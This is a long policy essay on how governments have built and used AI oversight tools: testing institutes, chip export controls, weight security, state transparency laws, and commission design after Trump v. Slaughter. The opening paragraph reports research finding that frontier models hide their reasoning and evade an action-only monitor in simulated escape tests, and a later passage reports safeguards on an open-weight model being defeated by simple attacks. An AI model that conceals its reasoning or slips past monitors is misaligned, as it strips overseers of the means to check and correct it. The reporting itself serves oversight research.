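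The UK AI Security Institute has also kept studying the loss of control that first worried its founders. In May 2026, its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used interviews with 25 experts to study how people might lose the ability to audit and monitor AI. In December, the institute gave an answer, based partly on test results, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told recent models to escape a weak simulated enclosure, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute concluded that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

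Those results support the case for slowing down, but the institute cannot act on them because it is not a regulator and American companies build most frontier models. CAISI has no power to delay a release either. Before either body could be used to slow development, legislators would have to decide which test results should stop a release and who could enforce that decision.

### Chip export controls

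American officials have changed the purpose of the chip controls more often than the law behind them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, saying China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had given a wider aim. He said America could no longer settle for being a couple of generations ahead in such technologies and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

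The bureau tightened the controls in 2023, after the chipmaker Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a licensing system for most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, calling it too bureaucratic.

Trump's officials also found other uses for the controls. In April 2025 they blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to meet the 2023 limits, and in July they reversed the decision. Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", and he linked the sales to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

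Policy then moved back towards denying Chinese companies advanced chips. These companies had been renting chips they could not import from data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

In four years, officials have used one licensing power to hold back China's army, lengthen America's lead, keep China dependent on American chips, bargain over trade and raise money. The first two aims require selling China less and the others require selling it more. People who want their country to lead can disagree about whether to sell more or less, because a country can lead by having better AI than its rival or by supplying the chips its rival depends on.

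Congress has spent much more on this instrument than on testing. A Senate bill would give the bureau $414.2 million for 2027 to protect technology from foreign adversaries, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is more than twice what the bureau received in 2025 and about twenty times what the House committee proposed for CAISI. This comparison overstates the difference because the bureau also licenses many goods other than AI chips.

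The restraint camp is unsure whether the controls help it. Nick Marsh worked closely with the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, and reports in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that opinions there vary. The controls deny China computing power, which might give America time to spend on safety. But they also encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips, like chips made in China, are harder to find, which makes a treaty harder to verify. America may also see less reason to sign a treaty if it becomes confident of winning. Marsh would rather let China buy chips with built-in devices that report their location.

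Export controls also cannot slow American developers, because they apply only to what Americans supply to foreigners. An American company can fill a data centre in Texas with the best chips and train any model it likes. Marsh says restraint would require the government to first compile a register of advanced chips at home and abroad. It would then pay for equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones, and employ a few thousand inspectors to install and check it. Finally, the United States and China would have to agree to use this system. He thinks waiting makes verification harder, because there are more chips to find every year.

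### Security of model weights

Companies protect their model weights, mostly at their own expense. In 2024 researchers at RAND set out five levels of protection, the highest meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Both the national-lead and restraint camps support such protection. The Trump administration's Action Plan asks agencies to help developers guard against spies and disloyal employees.

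Nobody outside the companies can easily tell how well this has worked, because thieves and victims have little reason to disclose a theft. But the spread of one dangerous ability gives some idea of how much securing weights helps. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company withheld the weights and gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. On 14 August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities, and it later published the model's weights.

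Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques defeated the Chinese model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated attacks. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI also found it to be the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. So guarding Mythos's weights and restricting access to it gave defenders roughly four months. That was useful, but Anthropic also kept a commercial advantage during those months, and nothing required it or anyone else to stop developing more capable models.

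Marsh doubts that the strongest security would help the restraint camp. It would greatly reduce theft, but it could also hide a company's progress from the public and governments, making it easier to build superintelligence in secret. He adds that a developer expecting rivals to steal its models has less reason to race ahead. If a company did decide to pause, though, good security would stop a rival from stealing its best model and continuing from there.

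### Transparency and whistleblower laws

Senator Scott Wiener wrote California's transparency law after the governor vetoed his stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, describe their tests when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office. It also protects certain employees who report dangers, but it sets no safety standard.

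New York passed a similar law in December 2025 that applies from January 2027. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Opponents took the law seriously enough to campaign against Alex Bores, who co-wrote it, when he ran for Congress. A political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president made him its first target.

Companies have published plans under California's law, and at least one outside group has tried to use them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the plan required those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. The Midas Project could make the accusation because the plan was public, but only the state's attorney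 general can seek a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation.

It is too soon to judge the whistleblower protection. Californian officials must publish anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports each year, starting in 2027. Even these summaries may show little of the law's effect, since a law can also work by making managers more careful.

Of the four instruments, this one has come closest to creating a legal check on companies. A developer must follow its own plan, so a promise in it to stop training at a certain level of danger would be legally binding. But the developer can change the plan if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The state would have to set a minimum standard that companies could not rewrite in order to restrain one that wanted to continue.

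The federal government does not control these laws and has tried to weaken them. The Action Plan proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such rules in court.

### The Action Plan

The administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", in July 2025 (House Science Committee, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, 2026). The plan is the best single guide to American officials' goals. Its section on regulation describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". In the plan, the administration also asks NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its widely used guide to AI risks, Kraus notes.

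But the plan doesn't serve only accelerationists. It assigns CAISI to test frontier models for national security threats, proposes research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls. It also suggests using location checks built into chips to detect whether any have reached hostile countries, which is close to what Marsh wants for a treaty. The same checks could help keep chips out of China or reassure China that America was keeping to an agreement.

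The plan contains no condition under which American developers should stop. It includes many of the tools that the restraint camp wants, but uses all of them for winning. In NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, CAISI invited outside experts to help it deliver on the plan. Yet the administration and Congress have provided less than a fifth of what IFP thinks the centre's share of the work would cost, which suggests that testing was not among their priorities.

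### The government of the day

The simplest explanation is that capacity serves whoever holds office, and the American record supports this well. Lutnick replaced the testing institute's purpose without a new law. His officials then renegotiated its agreements with companies, and the White House chose who could lead it. Chip policy shifted just as easily from selling less to selling more, then partly back.

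Britain is harder to explain this way. Its centre-left government renamed its institute four months before Trump's officials renamed theirs, and dropped some of the same subjects. Kraus attributes the wider retreat from talk of safety partly to American pressure, but also to rivalry with China, lobbying and growing evidence that AI was profitable. France, for instance, had turned against strict European rules before Trump's election. A different American president might therefore have moved in the same direction, though perhaps not as far.

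The government also does not always have a single aim. In June, some officials were cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's models while others were taking applications for a programme to sell American AI abroad (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*). Transformer reports that the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed Commerce to help restore access, and that another adviser pushed for terms that industry would like. Control shifted among these officials from week to week.

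### The security agencies

Leicht expects power over AI to shift to security agencies no matter who governs, because frightened officials will always find a reason to keep control. The June 2026 order on testing is some evidence for this. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Leicht argues that once the evidence is secret, only the agencies that hold it can claim to understand the problem.

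Britain has moved in a similar direction. Its institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In 2025, a former AI chief at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director. The institute still publishes a great deal, so working closely with security agencies does not have to prevent publication.

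Security officials also lose arguments, since people who put military advantage first would hardly have approved H200 sales to China. Leicht himself mentions that CAISI, which had seemed finished, came back into favour because its staff were good. His forecast may well be right, but the process he worries about most is only months old.

### The developers

AI companies have reasons to like the present arrangement. CAISI's first duty is to be industry's contact in government, and its tests are formally voluntary. Developers get expert advice on their models' flaws and can tell customers that a government has examined the models. The companies that asked for chip sales to China also got much of what they wanted.

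None of this proves capture, which, as Wei and colleagues define it, requires that industry influence cause harm to the public. OpenAI's request for a better-funded CAISI could be an attempt to strengthen a friendly tester and avoid a stricter regulator, but a company that wanted competent testing would ask for the same thing. The industry is also divided. Anthropic supports chip controls that Nvidia opposes, and it suffered more from the government in 2026 than any other developer. The best evidence of capture would be a case in which CAISI found a serious danger in an American model and officials hid the finding to protect the company, but no such case is publicly known.

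### Continued development or a future halt

Using any of these tools for restraint requires another decision, and delaying it favours accelerationists because development continues in the meantime. Even the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June restricted who could use them and did not stop the company from training the next one.

But development would also have continued if nobody had built the tools. The tools helped accelerationists only if they made AI easier to sell or a ban harder to pass. It is plausible that they made AI easier to sell, since British testing has helped companies improve safeguards, and safer products are easier to release. Showing that they made a ban harder to pass would require evidence that legislators rejected stronger measures because they thought testing was enough. The California case suggests otherwise, since the governor vetoed the stronger bill first and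 transparency was what its supporters could still get.

Some advocates of a halt think that building capacity now is in their interest. In *Time* in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an end to large training runs worldwide and for tracking every AI chip sold. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, urge governments to build an "off switch" even before agreeing to use it. The switch would consist of the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development. Marsh likewise wants more AI experts in government, because few officials yet understand what the companies are trying to build. He admits that those experts could help a president take control of the industry, but considers this a minor drawback.

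They are right that no government could enforce a halt without knowing where the chips are. But their argument supports building a complete chip register, tested equipment for preventing training, and joint inspection with China, none of which exists. Governments have mostly built other things: a small American testing centre, a larger British one, and a licensing system aimed at China that may make a treaty harder to verify. The restraint camp's clearest gain so far is published government evidence that advanced models are getting harder to monitor, which advocates of a halt can use to argue their case.

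The camp concerned with rights and dispersed power has lost the most in the testing institutes. Both institutes gave up or played down work on bias and misinformation but kept testing for weapons and cyberattack risks through every change of name. The same camp has done better elsewhere. State transparency laws let outsiders check on powerful companies, and the House committee that backed CAISI also voted 29 to 0 for a public research network that would give universities computing power they lack.

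### Patterns and guesses

| Instrument | Who runs it | Main use so far | Ends it has mostly served | What restraint would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American testing centre | Commerce Department, under growing White House influence | Mostly private tests of American models, public tests of Chinese ones | National lead, with some benefit to restraint | A law that delays models with dangerous test results |
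| British testing institute | British government | Finding flaws for developers to fix, research on oversight | Restraint, through evidence, and fast progress, through safer products | A regulator with power over foreign developers |
| Chip export controls | Commerce Department | Limiting China's computing power, with exceptions for sales | National lead, and at times trade and revenue | A chip register, a treaty and limits on training at home |
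| Security of model weights | The companies | Keeping models from thieves and rivals | National lead and the companies' own profits | A decision to stop training |
| State transparency laws | California, and New York from 2027 | Making safety plans public | Dispersed power, with some benefit to restraint | A minimum standard that companies cannot rewrite |

Three findings here are well established. The US executive branch has repeatedly changed the purpose of a testing body or licensing power without asking Congress. When their governments changed, both testing institutes kept working on weapons and cyberattacks but moved away from social harms. None of the laws behind these instruments yet gives officials a clear power to stop an American company from training a more capable model.

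Other conclusions are guesses from a few cases, because only two testing institutes are well documented and each has been through one change of governing party. Nobody knows whether the next American president would restore the old mission, keep the new one or let the NSA take over. The different treatment of Chinese and American models may reflect favouritism, secrecy rules or a wish not to lose the companies' cooperation. It is also uncertain how much the chip controls have slowed China, and therefore how much they have served even the camp that pressed hardest for them.

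On this evidence, American federal capacity has mainly served the goal of a national lead in AI, as each administration defined it. Advocates of restraint have gained knowledge and a pool of trained people. These would matter a great deal if a government decided on a halt, but it is still unclear whether they make that decision more likely.

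## Can the purpose of a shared tool be fixed in advance?

For more than a century, Congress shielded some agencies from a new president's control by putting independent commissions in charge of them. The members served long, overlapping terms, and the president could dismiss them only for a cause such as neglect of duty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had five members with seven-year terms, at most three of them from one party. A commerce secretary gave the American testing institute a new purpose in a single announcement, which an AI commission on this model might have prevented.

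### Commissions after *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused them of no misconduct and said only that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he was entitled to do this. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who uses part of that power must answer to the president and Congress cannot restrict their dismissal. The Court overruled a 1935 decision that had protected FTC members on the theory that their work was partly legislative and partly judicial.

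Roberts counted three of the FTC's activities as executive: writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies in its own hearings, and suing in court. An AI commission that licensed models or fined developers would do at least one of these. Its members could still have seven-year terms, but a new president could dismiss them all on the first day. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss the members of dozens of existing commissions at will.

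A footnote in the opinion matters even more to camps that distrust each other. When the Court has found a limit on dismissal unconstitutional, it has usually struck out the limit and left the rest of the law in force. Suppose accelerationists accept a powerful AI commission only because its members will be independent. If a court then strikes out the limit on dismissal, the commission keeps its powers and the president controls them. Congress could write that the powers lapse if the limit is struck out, but then any company that wanted to be rid of the commission could try to do it by challenging the limit.

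Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, asked whether Congress would have given commissions so much power had it known that presidents would control them. He calls this a ratchet, because Congress can grant a power by simple majority but needs two thirds of both houses to take it back if the president vetoes the attempt.

Roberts defends the ruling by arguing that voters should know whom to blame. He adds that independent agencies were never free of politics and often just depended more on Congress. That is a reasonable view of democracy, but it means control of a federal AI commission could change at every presidential election.

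The ruling concerns the president's power under the federal Constitution, so it does not stop states from creating independent commissions. It also leaves the Federal Reserve alone. In a second case that day, the Court upheld the Fed governors' protection from removal because of the bank's distinct history, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that decision more narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not let a governor argue her case. A new AI commission would have no comparable history.

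### Information without the power to give orders

An agency that can only gather information is harder to misuse than one that can give orders, and it might also be easier to protect. Roberts wrote that Congress may still create independent bodies to help with its own work, and he cited an earlier case that distinguished enforcement from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An AI testing office that reported to Congress might qualify.

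But elsewhere in the opinion he calls investigative powers "quintessentially executive", and he says that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties. The legal status of an office that could compel a company to hand over test results would therefore be uncertain. A safer design would have the office ask for the results and leave a congressional committee to issue a subpoena if the company refused. That would be slower, and Congress could still close the office by cutting its budget, as it did with its Office of Technology Assessment.

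Information powers have survived where legislatures enacted them. The government abandoned the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and Winter and Bullock note that some conservatives objected to the rule's reliance on the Defense Production Act. State laws have lasted longer. In July, Illinois became the third state to impose reporting duties, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

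The obvious cost is that such an agency can only warn people about a dangerous release, and somebody else has to stop it.

### Purposes, reasons and appeals

Congress can also write an agency's purpose into law, list the grounds on which it may act, and require it to give reasons that a court can review, as in the drug regulation that Dean Ball holds up as a model.

How well this protects companies depends on the wording. The FTC may forbid "unfair or deceptive" practices, an idea Roberts calls startlingly abstract. In 2024 the commission tried to ban nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, which Gorsuch cites as an example of how readily agencies use broad powers. Narrow wording has protected companies better in the AI disputes so far, since Anthropic defeated the Pentagon under the law that mentions an "adversary" but not under the one that mentions "any person".

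Giving reasons and hearing appeals also takes time, which matters if a model can do harm within days. These procedures constrain what officials do much more than what they fail to do. The Supreme Court repeated in *Slaughter* that the executive decides how aggressively to enforce the law. Even if a statute said that an AI agency exists to prevent catastrophes, a judge would be unlikely to order the agency to act against a particular model.

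### Expiry dates

A law that expires after a few years forces the legislature to reconsider it. It also reverses Gorsuch's ratchet. Opponents of a permanent power need both houses and usually the president to repeal it, but they can end an expiring one by blocking its renewal in one house.

The best-known American test is section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It let investigators demand business records relevant to terrorism, and Congress gave it an expiry date. Officials secretly used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and Congress renewed it several times before Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. When the section next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection, and in 2020 it let the section lapse. The expiry date gave critics leverage, but only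 once they knew what the government was doing.

An agency that may close in three years will struggle to hire people who have better offers from AI companies. Its powers may also expire in the middle of a crisis, or when a small group of legislators can demand something unrelated in exchange for renewal. The only expiry date in the recent proposals for private AI auditors applied to the auditors. An early version of California's SB 813, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes it, would have ended each auditor's official status after three years unless it applied again. The law that passed requires a state agency to review its criteria regularly but sets no such limit.

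### Dividing control

Another way to protect a purpose is to require several people or institutions to agree before an agency acts. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's right to set general procedures for agencies. On a five-member commission with three members from the president's party, a rule requiring four votes would give the other party a veto. Congress could also forbid the commission to act when too many seats are empty, which would let the Senate stop its work by refusing to confirm new members.

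However, Congress can't simply keep a veto for itself. Over fifty years it passed nearly 300 provisions that let it cancel executive decisions without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled against this kind of veto in 1983.

Shared control has often led to inaction. The Federal Election Commission has six seats, at most three for each party, and needs four votes to act. It has often deadlocked, and for most of 2020 it had too few members to decide anything. The president can now also leave an agency unable to act by firing its members. After Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lacked a quorum for most of the year.

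Divided control protects accelerationists better than it protects people who want restraint. A rule that requires four votes makes it harder to restrict AI companies, and accelerationists lose little if the commission deadlocks. If a government wants to race and would rather not examine a model, the rule does nothing to make it run tests. People who want restraint need a different kind of safeguard, such as a duty to publish results by a fixed date, which officials would violate by doing nothing.

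### Private verifiers

The president can dismiss officials but not the staff of a private company, so *Slaughter* makes private oversight more attractive. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposed that a public commission license several private regulators and that AI developers choose whether to join one. A developer that met its regulator's standards could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The regulator could withdraw this protection if the developer broke the standards. The commission would periodically audit each regulator and decide whether to renew its licence.

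This would keep politicians away from technical judgements and let regulators try different methods. But if the commission were federal, the president could fire its members and put pressure on any regulator whose findings were inconvenient. Competition might also lead regulators to be lenient. The US government gave official status to a few credit-rating agencies, and the sellers of securities paid these agencies to rate them. Before the crash of 2008, the agencies gave their top grade to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

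The scheme also leaves the camps' original disagreement unresolved. Ball takes much of the idea from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. As he explains in Hyperdimensional, she distinguishes democratic questions, such as how much catastrophic risk a society will tolerate, from technical questions about how to stay within that limit. The public is supposed to answer the democratic questions before private regulators answer the technical ones. If the camps hire regulators before the public has set a limit, the regulators will have to choose a level of risk themselves.

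California has come close to doing this with SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to publish criteria for auditors to qualify as official "independent verification organizations", but sets no date for approving the first one. The agency must set up procedures for suspending a verifier over conflicts of interest, false statements or security lapses. Companies may pay their verifiers, but the payment can't depend on the result. No company has to use a verifier, though a court may consider an audit as evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system.

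The law sets no safety standard for verifiers to apply. An earlier version would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but legislators removed the commission in August. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the change but still opposed the bill. It argued that the state was creating official auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit or what the audit should examine. The industry has an interest in delay, but the criticism is fair, and it applies to deferring such decisions in general.

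Illinois's audit requirement has a clearer, narrower purpose. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance with the state's law, and must publish a redacted report. The law requires developers to write and follow their own safety plans, so an auditor could find that a company had fully complied with a weak plan.

None of these arrangements has a track record yet. Fathom, which supports the idea, reports that Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has ordered a feasibility study. A draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license the verifiers. Even a well-designed scheme will depend on tests that may not work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations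 that measure what assessors want to know.

### Flexible or fixed?

The flexible definitions and delegated authority that Winter and Bullock recommend would let an agency respond when a cheap new model turns out to be dangerous. But a later director can use the same discretion to exempt the president's allies, or to write the definition so that it covers only one company.

Legislators sometimes choose rigid rules for this reason. Early drafts of SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill, had a definition that officials could update more easily. Winter and Bullock think its sponsors probably added the fixed threshold of $100 million to assure start-ups that the bill would never apply to them. That threshold was obsolete within months. A flexible one would have lasted longer but given start-ups less assurance.

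The European Union tried to make its AI Act both stable and adaptable. Officials can amend the technical annexes, but not the central definitions or the decision to regulate models instead of the companies that make them. It is now often unclear whether a developer that modifies an existing model has made a new one and must take on the duties that come with it.

A law's stated purpose can also become outdated. The Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model helping make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. This makes it hard for a government to use the law against, say, a chatbot whose politics it dislikes. But the definition would also exclude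 a model that helped a small group win an election by deceiving millions of voters.

The earlier example of camps A and B gives a rough idea of what a poor fit costs. Limits that cut the losing camp's harm from 8 to 4 seemed to help almost everyone, but that calculation assumed that the limited tool would still work when danger came. Suppose it fits the danger with probability *f* and is otherwise useless. If A has a probability *p* of controlling it, A's expected net value is

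3f − 1 + 0.7 × (6p − 4(1 − p))

With an even chance of control, the limited tool is worth 3*f* − 0.3 to A, compared with 1.3 for the unlimited tool. A should therefore prefer the limits if they would fit more than about 53 per cent of the time. If A has an 80 per cent chance of control, it should prefer them only if *f* is above about 81 per cent. If A has a 20 per cent chance, the unlimited tool is worse for it than no tool, and the limited one is worth building only if *f* is above 80 per cent. So when one camp is the clear favourite to govern, both camps need to be fairly sure what the danger will look like before they should choose the limited tool. Winter and Bullock start from the assumption that nobody is sure of this.

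Legislators can reduce the conflict by allowing the facts a tool relies on to be updated freely while fixing in law what can be done with them. For example, an agency might update the list of models it tests as often as it likes, but use the results only in ways the law specifies. An if-then rule goes further by tying a specific action to a condition that the camps agree on beforehand, such as a particular test result.

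### A testing agency under three governments

An agency might have the power to require any frontier developer to hand over information and submit its models for testing. It could publish what it finds, but it couldn't block a release.

A government determined to race would probably publish little about American models and a lot about foreign ones, much as the administration has done with its existing testing centre. It could tell the armed forces what it learned about the models' hacking abilities and help companies fix whatever was delaying their products. The tool that the restraint camp had built would then serve the industry and weapons research.

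A government that wanted a halt would publish every alarming result quickly. It could also ask for more and more information until developers spent much of their time answering. Still, no company would have to stop, and the government would need to persuade Congress to go further. Accelerationists might find this annoying, but they could still win the argument.

The third government wants to punish one company. It could demand records at short notice, test that company's models repeatedly, and reveal a flaw without mentioning that competitors' models share it. It could then use the agency's findings to justify action under other laws. Gorsuch warns that a business out of favour with the White House might get through one agency's investigation and then face a new rule or prosecution from another, since the president now directs them all.

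### Adding a power to suspend releases

Now suppose the same agency can suspend the release of any model it considers dangerous. The government that wants to race gains very little from this power, because it can leave it unused. It might occasionally suspend a Chinese model and tell the public that any American model it hasn't suspended must be safe.

The government that wants a halt gains much more. It could suspend each new model, citing any risk its tests had not ruled out. But the power covers only releases, so developers could keep training models and using them internally, where outsiders would know least about them. A company might reach superintelligence this way without asking to release it.

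The power to suspend AI models would let a vindictive government harm a company before a judge could intervene. Even though the court moved quickly, Anthropic got its first order against the Pentagon 17 days after it sued, which is a long time for a company whose competitors are launching new products. Officials could also get much of what they wanted just by threatening a suspension.

For people who want restraint, then, the power to suspend is valuable mainly while they govern. Their opponents can ignore it, and anyone who wants to hurt a company can use it. Limits would help, but each has a price:

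| Misuse | Possible limit | Cost of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding results about American models | Publish all results by a deadline and explain any redactions | Attackers may learn of a flaw before the developer fixes it |
| Singling out one company | Run the same tests on all comparable models | An urgent finding may have to wait |
| Suspending every new model in turn | End each suspension after 30 days unless a court extends it | A dangerous model may come out before anyone has fixed it |
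| Suspending a critic's product | List the permitted grounds and pay compensation for unlawful orders | Officials may hesitate when the danger is real |
| Never suspending anything | Make suspension automatic after a specified test result | A badly chosen test may stop harmless models and miss dangerous ones |

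## What would it cost to settle the goals first?

Courts can strike down the limits on an agency and presidents can work around them, so a camp may prefer not to build shared tools with its opponents yet. It could insist on arguing about goals first, or pursue its own tools and try to outvote everyone else. Or the camps could set aside their disagreement about goals and agree only to prevent outcomes that all of them reject.

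### The case for open argument

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposed both a goal and a governance tool in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) to the Trump administration. It compared superintelligence to nerve gas and argued that no person, company or government should try to build it. It also asked for a law making the American testing institute an independent regulator outside the Commerce Department, with authority to enforce safety standards.

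The group got neither. The Commerce Department kept the institute and removed "safety" from its name. But ControlAI's supporters knew what they were backing, and nobody can claim that the institute's new mission is what the group had in mind. A stated aim also helps the public hold officials to account. If an agency's founders say it exists to keep dangerous models off the market, voters can ask how many it has stopped. A promise only to build capacity is harder to check, because almost any activity would fulfill it.

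Advocates of a halt have another reason to be open about their goal. If they only ever ask for what their opponents will accept, they may never win support for what they think necessary. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have turned to the public after their circle had long treated mass persuasion as a distraction. Soares has toured to promote their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In March 2026 he and Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, spoke at a San Francisco protest against the AI race.

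Moderate proposals have not reliably won agreement either. California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans, audits and whistleblower protection, and leading AI companies still fought it. If a modest bill meets as much opposition as an ambitious one, its supporters may as well propose the bill they want. But California passed a weaker transparency law the following year.

There is only a little evidence that open argument changes minds. John Sherman, a television producer who says he knew nothing about AI, came across Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* and now runs a nonprofit that warns about extinction. Gizmodo reports that in June 2026, three years after an open letter called for a six-month pause, Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible. But the company's reason was its own evidence that AI models were beginning to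 improve their successors, and this may have persuaded it more than campaigners did.

The public is still far from supporting a halt on these grounds. The San Francisco protest drew a couple of hundred people at most, and in a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. Sherman therefore wants to reach people through "side roads" such as children's safety and data centres. That may recruit them faster, but it postpones the argument about goals among the movement's own members, because someone who joins to stop a data centre behind a school hasn't agreed to a worldwide halt.

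### What the delay would cost

Arguments about goals are slow, and nothing forces them to end. LawAI recounts that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, tried for months to find one Democrat who would join him on a bill overriding state AI laws. A debate about whether the United States should try to win the AI race or call it off could last much longer than that negotiation over a policy tool. If agencies were created only after the debate ended, staffing them would take years more.

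Companies would keep training models while the goals were being debated, so the delay would hurt the restraint camp most, even though its members are among the most eager to have that debate.

The example of camps A and B gives a rough idea of the trade. Suppose they settle the tool's purpose first and agree not to use it against each other. The argument delays the tool, which is then worth 5 in an emergency instead of 10. Each camp's expected net value is

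0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5

If camps A and B have an even chance of control, building at once is worth 1.3 to each, so both should build. If A has only a 20 per cent chance, building at once is worth −1.64 to A, so A should insist on settling the purpose first. But it is worth 4.24 to B, so B has a strong incentive to say there is no time to talk. With these numbers, both camps prefer to build at once only when A's chance is between about 42 and 58 per cent.

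A camp that expects to lose control should therefore be wary when the likely winner urges everyone to build now and argue about goals later. But the calculation also assumes that the winner keeps to the settlement. If it doesn't, the camps have suffered the delay and still face the original danger, and at even odds each can expect to lose 0.2.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had led her to support it.

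The 269-page draft proposed a trade. Frontier developers would face federal duties on transparency and incident reporting. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft also covered whistleblowers and independent verification organisations. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would get more money and a firmer legal basis. In return, the federal government would override many state laws on AI development for three years.

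People in AI policy had discussed such a trade before. Leicht called it a "grand bargain" in *A Coalition For The Future* in 2025, after a conference that brought together safety advocates and accelerationists. Almost everyone he met there would have accepted it if they could. He also found deep distrust, as each side wondered whether the other was sincere and whether outmanoeuvring them would get a better result.

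The distrust prevailed. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described the draft as the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argued that new federal rules did not justify stopping states from passing their own, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a prominent safety group, ran advertisements against Trahan. One ended by urging viewers to oppose preemption while showing images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

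That description of the advertisements comes from *The Flood* by Leicht, who liked the draft bill. He writes that they linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and didn't mention that the bill would create federal safety rules.

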